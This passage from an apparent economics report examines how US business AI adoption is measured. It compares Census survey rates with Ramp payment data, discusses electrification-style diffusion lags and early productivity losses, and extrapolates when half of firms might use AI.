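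Nonresponse could bias the rate in either direction. AI users might reply more often because they are more comfortable with online forms, or less often because they are growing fast and have no time. The top size class also puts a firm with 20 workers in the same group as one with 50,000. If the largest companies reply less often than the rest of that class, these weights will not correct for the difference, and the employment-weighted rate could be the most biased.

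But the bias would have to be very large to explain the gap with Ramp or the executive survey. For a true rate of 50% to appear as 18%, non-users would have to be more than four times as likely as users to reply.

Sampling error is a separate problem and is small here. The Bureau surveys only some businesses, and another random sample would have given a slightly different result. The Bureau estimates this error by dividing the sample into ten groups and recalculating the rate without each group in turn. For a rate of 18%, a simple random sample of 117,000 would have a 90% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If AI users are less willing to reply, however, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. The Bureau has no direct measure of such biases and warns that its standard errors do not include them.

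### Ramp's case against the Census Bureau

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argued for most of 2025 that the Bureau was undercounting AI use. Official rates of 3% to 9% seemed implausible to Kharazian when payments to AI companies were rising quickly. Kharazian also expects AI to affect productivity first in jobs that the original question largely left out, such as those in finance and sales. The broadened question might be criticized for picking up weaker uses, but Kharazian responds that a huge share of American work takes place in the back office.

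Bonney and colleagues defended the Bureau's original aim of capturing significant use, arguing that this is the use that matters if generative AI is to transform the economy. The aim was reasonable, but Kharazian was right that the question sorted firms more by where they used AI than by how much. A company could answer no even if it handled all its customer complaints with AI, while a printer could answer yes after using AI on a single brochure.

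However, the question's wording accounts for little of the difference between the two series. In September 2025, Ramp's rate was about 44% and the BTOS rate about 10%, a gap of 34 points. The gap was 29 points in December, after the Bureau broadened its question, and about 32 points in October 2026.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who Ramp's customers are. They differ from other firms in more than size and industry, because Ramp's rates are high even for the kinds of business that use AI least in the BTOS. Ramp's rate is 50.0% among small businesses and 60.9% in manufacturing, where the BTOS found about 12% in late 2025. The difference is smaller in health care, where the rate is 42.5% in Ramp's data and 27.6% in the BTOS. Ramp (2025) conceded it was "a fair criticism" that firms that had already chosen an AI-oriented spending platform would be more likely to adopt AI.

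Ramp also misses some use, including free tools and employees' personal accounts. In December 2025 only 4.3% of its customers paid Google for AI, and Kharazian thinks this leaves out many that use Gemini at no extra charge through Google's office software. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) lists AI features built into other software as another omission. But Ramp also counts subscriptions that nobody uses. The index could understate AI use among Ramp's own customers while greatly overstating it for American businesses in general.

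Ramp sells a product for managing AI spending. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt its payment data, but its commentary needs more caution. In June 2026 Ramp wrote that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", although its index stood at 55.9% that September and had risen by 12 points in a year. Other writers sometimes overlook that the data covers only Ramp's customers. The FRED Blog's summary of the index, for example, says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI.

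### Which measure to use

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of American businesses that use AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of the workforce that uses generative AI on the job. The Survey of Business Uncertainty gives an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. The supplement's question about workers' tasks is better than the headline BTOS rate for finding out whether anyone at a firm uses AI, although it too probably undercounts. Ramp's index is most useful for following paid demand from month to month, especially when customers move between suppliers. For instance, the share of Ramp customers paying the AI developer SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% in September 2026 to 6.3% in October. The BTOS's regular AI questions do not cover suppliers.

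## What the adoption rates show about diffusion lags

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in early October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT came out. Many people take this low rate as evidence that AI will change the economy slowly. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Capable AI is already available to almost any firm that wants it.
2. Most firms do not use it.
3. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, even after they worked well.
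4. AI's effect on the economy will therefore come years or decades after the capabilities that make it possible.

The Census figures are direct evidence only that most firms do not use AI. Whether this reflects a diffusion lag depends on why they do not use it and on how closely AI resembles earlier technologies. The economist Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest general-purpose technology and notes that earlier ones sped up productivity growth, but says nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the whole economy.

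### The electrification precedent

Electricity is the usual example of a long lag. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove every machine. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. In a San Francisco Fed timeline (2026), commercial electric lighting emerges in 1879, unit drive starts to spread in the 1900s, and factories change in the 1920s. According to Warren Devine's 1983 history of the change, which Goldschlag cites, electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity.

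The length of the lag depends on the starting date. In a speech, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly put electricity's lag at nearly 100 years, counting from Michael Faraday's work on electric current around 1830. The bank's timeline places the foundations of AI in the 1930s to 1950s, so a 100-year lag would end between the 2030s and the 2050s. A 45-year lag starting with ChatGPT would end in 2067. Electrification shows that AI's lag could be long, but not when it will end.

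### What firms do with AI once they have it

The argument also depends on a delay between a firm's first use of AI and any visible gain. The AI supplement of winter 2025–26 gives some evidence of this delay, because most firms that used AI used it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of them had AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Of the firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing.

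The paper also reports that 66% of users relied on AI solely to assist with tasks, but that cannot be a share of all AI users. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists who answered each question. Nationally, 51.5% of AI-using firms chose "none of the above" when asked whether AI had supplemented, replaced or added any tasks. The 66% is almost certainly a share of the remaining 48.5%, or about 32% of AI users. Other published numbers fit this reading. A poster on *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 91% as the share that used AI to assist with tasks, whether or not it also replaced or added any. That is 44% of all AI users, which matches the share Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*.

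The paper's abstract says that AI reduced employment in 2% of firms, but the Bureau asked only firms that used AI about its effect on jobs. Among them, 2.0% reported fewer jobs because of AI, 2.3% reported more, and 95.7% reported no change. About 18% of firms used AI at the time, so only about 0.4% of all firms cut jobs because of it.

Tabarrok also reports that 64% of AI users changed nothing about their business to use it. Another 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. Most of these firms resemble early electrified factories that attached a new motor to the old shafts. Few firms show signs of deeper change. About a tenth of AI users said AI had taken over tasks from employees. Within that group, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

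### Productivity losses in early industrial use

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of what happens after adoption. It finds a J-curve in American factories, in which productivity first falls and later rises. The main source is a mandatory 2021 Census survey of manufacturing plants, which had a 68% response rate. Managers reported whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared it with each plant's total factor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and other inputs combined).

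A plant one standard deviation higher on the AI-use index was 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar plants. This comparison could understate the loss, since better-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI. The researchers therefore compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, which used more AI. If the managers' answer is related to productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the two groups can be used to estimate the effect of AI. With this method, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44%.

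That estimate describes marginal adopters, the plants that used AI heavily only because expertise was no obstacle. They made up about 3% of the sample in an April 2025 draft. McElheran and colleagues put the loss at over 60 percentage points in that draft, but the underlying estimate was 0.59 log points, a fall of about 45%. The two versions probably differ more in arithmetic than in results.

The plants that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. Older plants lost the most. Roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked. The April draft names two of these routines: reviewing performance indicators with front-line staff and making sure workers knew the production targets.

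Over a longer period, early adopters did better. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2% more from 2017 to 2021 for each standard deviation of AI use. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while manufacturing employment overall fell 1.5%. These figures leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The researchers also do not know when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasts.

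The direction of the early effect is more believable than its size. Nobody can fully test the assumption behind the 44%, and plants whose managers see no shortage of AI expertise may also be unusual in other ways. But when the researchers followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each firm with its own past, they again found a loss, of about 2%. All of this AI predates ChatGPT. Rebuilding a production line around machine vision disrupts a business far more than giving its accountants a chatbot, so the early loss could be much smaller for generative AI.

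Later evidence from large companies is mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a J-curve in profitability among companies that built AI deeply into their processes, but little effect on productivity. In the four-country survey reported in the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, 89% of executives reported no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years.

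### Productivity in the whole economy

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, and economists disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the factory study, thinks the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also saw signs of AI gains in the revised figures available by March 2026, and noted that the economist Jason Furman had come to share Brynjolfsson's view.

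Federal Reserve staff disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude from evidence gathered mostly by June 2026 that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth. They attribute the recent pickup in that growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggests that another cause is tighter immigration policy, which raised average productivity by removing many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction.

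The Fed staff have the stronger case so far. The supplement gives reason to expect a small effect, since about half of AI-using firms reported no effect on anyone's tasks. But the effect would also be small if AI had little to offer most firms, so a small effect now does not show that a large one will follow. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

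### Competing explanations of the low rate

Kristina McElheran, who led the factory study, blames inertia and adjustment costs. She told Eastwood in *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* that "it takes a while for firms and for people to adjust". A firm that improves one part of its operations has to bring the rest up to the same pace, or the parts no longer work together. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because people, organisations and institutions change slowly, however fast the models improve.

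In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use in 2021, which they read as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier. But plant managers mostly named other barriers. In the April draft of the factory study, 43% named cost and 28% the difficulty of finding a use for AI, while only 9% named employees' attitudes. The supplement is stronger evidence against the readiness explanation. If 64% of users adopted AI without changing anything, the need to reorganise cannot be what keeps most other firms from using it at all. Slow reorganisation better explains why the gains are small after adoption.

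Goldschlag, by contrast, notes the "remarkable speed" of AI adoption, while acknowledging that adoption is still low in many sectors. Electricity's share of manufacturing horsepower took 20 years to rise from 9% to 53%. The share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, or about 2 points a year. The AI use rate rose by 7.3 points in under 11 months. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, also found that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer did.

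These comparisons use different units. Horsepower measures how much of a factory's work electricity did, whereas the BTOS counts a firm as a user even if it only drafts the occasional advertisement with AI. A yes-or-no survey in 1909 would have counted every factory with even one electric motor, and its rate would probably have been well above 9%. AI adoption also looks fast only if the count begins with generative AI, since the ABS found little growth in AI use between 2016–18 and 2020–22.

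A third view is that firms have held back because AI could not yet do enough of their work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that talk of diffusion lags is an excuse for missing capabilities. He thinks a model that could do an employee's job would spread quickly, because a firm could take it on more easily than a new hire. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* offers some support, citing research in which leading models fell short of the average worker on most tasks.

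Missing capabilities cannot explain why similar firms with access to the same models make different choices. More than six in ten firms in the information sector reported no AI use in November 2025, although their work includes much writing and programming, which AI already did well. Models have improved quickly since then, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that models can complete increasingly long software tasks. If capability were the main limit, the use rate should have risen sharply. It rose faster after April 2026, but the increase over the whole period was only 7.3 points.

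### Firms that see no use for AI

In the winter of 2023–24, firms that did not plan to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. The answer had hardly changed two years later. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI gave this reason. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, a similar share cited privacy or security, 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. Firms could choose several reasons. North Carolina closely tracks the country on the supplement's main measures, so the national figures are probably similar.

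Taken at face value, this reason best fits the capability explanation, since a chatbot cannot repair a roof. It fits the slow organisational change explanation only if owners have overlooked real uses. Some surely have, because a roofer also writes estimates and chases unpaid bills, and a chatbot can help with both. The survey does not distinguish owners who considered AI and rejected it from owners who never looked. The answers are evidence against cost and scarce skills being major obstacles for these firms. They are compatible with fast adoption, but suggest that it could stop well short of 100%.

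Nationally, 56.2% of firms did not plan to use AI in the next six months. If 63% of those firms never find a use for it, then as a rough estimate, 35% of all firms will never use AI, and the use rate will level off at about 65%.

### When half of firms might use AI

How soon the rate reaches 50% depends heavily on that ceiling. Under the broadened question, the rate rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, 46 weeks (0.88 years) later. Extending these two points under different assumptions tests the assumptions and is not a forecast.

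Technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, with adoption growing slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near a ceiling. On this curve, the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that will adopt later grows by a constant percentage each year, so its natural logarithm rises in a straight line.

With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it was 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209 at the start and 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326 at the end. Its logarithm rose from −1.564 to −1.120, or by 0.504 a year. When half of firms use AI, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At that rate, reaching half would take 1.120 ÷ 0.504 = 2.2 more years.

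With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio of firms using AI to firms still to adopt it rose from 17.3 ÷ 42.7 = 0.405 to 24.6 ÷ 35.4 = 0.695. Its logarithm rose from −0.903 to −0.364, or by 0.612 a year. At a 50% use rate, 10% of firms are still to adopt, so the ratio is 50 ÷ 10 = 5 and its logarithm is 1.609. At the same yearly increase, going from 24.6% to 50% takes (1.609 + 0.364) ÷ 0.612 = 3.2 years.

A straight line rises by 7.3 ÷ 0.88 = 8.3 points a year and covers the remaining 25.4 points in 3.1 years.

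| Assumption | Years from early October 2026 to 50% | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 100% ceiling | 2.2 | End of 2028 |
| Logistic curve, 60% ceiling | 3.2 | End of 2029 |
| Straight line | 3.1 | Late 2029 |

The dates all extend the average pace of those 46 weeks, so their closeness understates the uncertainty. Linear growth would take 4.3 years to reach 50% at the slower pace of the first 22 weeks, and 2.4 years at the faster pace of the last 24. If adoption has a ceiling below 50%, it would never reach that level.

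### Why a yes-or-no rate cannot show the economic effect

Even knowing when adoption reaches 50% would reveal little about output. As The Economist points out, AI's effect on productivity depends on how widely firms adopt it, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task. The BTOS rate measures only the first, and a firm that already answers yes can increase its use many times over without changing the rate.

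Firms that already use AI have been using it more. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text the service produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount rose roughly fourfold, an increase that a count of adopters would miss. The researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and the amount of text doesn't measure its value. Still, a fourfold increase in nine months is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms need decades to find more uses for a new tool.

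Differences in firm size widen the gap between the use rate and the effect on output. Suppose each firm's output is proportional to its employment, and only firms with 250 or more employees use AI, which raises their output by 5%. The use rate would be only 0.9%, but national output would rise by 2.8% because these firms have 56.2% of employment. If instead every smaller firm used AI and gained 0.5%, the use rate would be 99.1%, but national output would rise by only 0.2%.

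*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions and tasks tend to perform better, and that those using it in more functions are also more likely to have cut jobs. Neither finding shows that AI was the cause. Successful firms, for example, may have more money to spend on AI.

If a few heavy users raise output first, the information sector is a likely place to see it, because it has the highest AI use rate. Since generative AI appeared, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector includes software publishers, and Carollo and colleagues note that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's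 gain may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.
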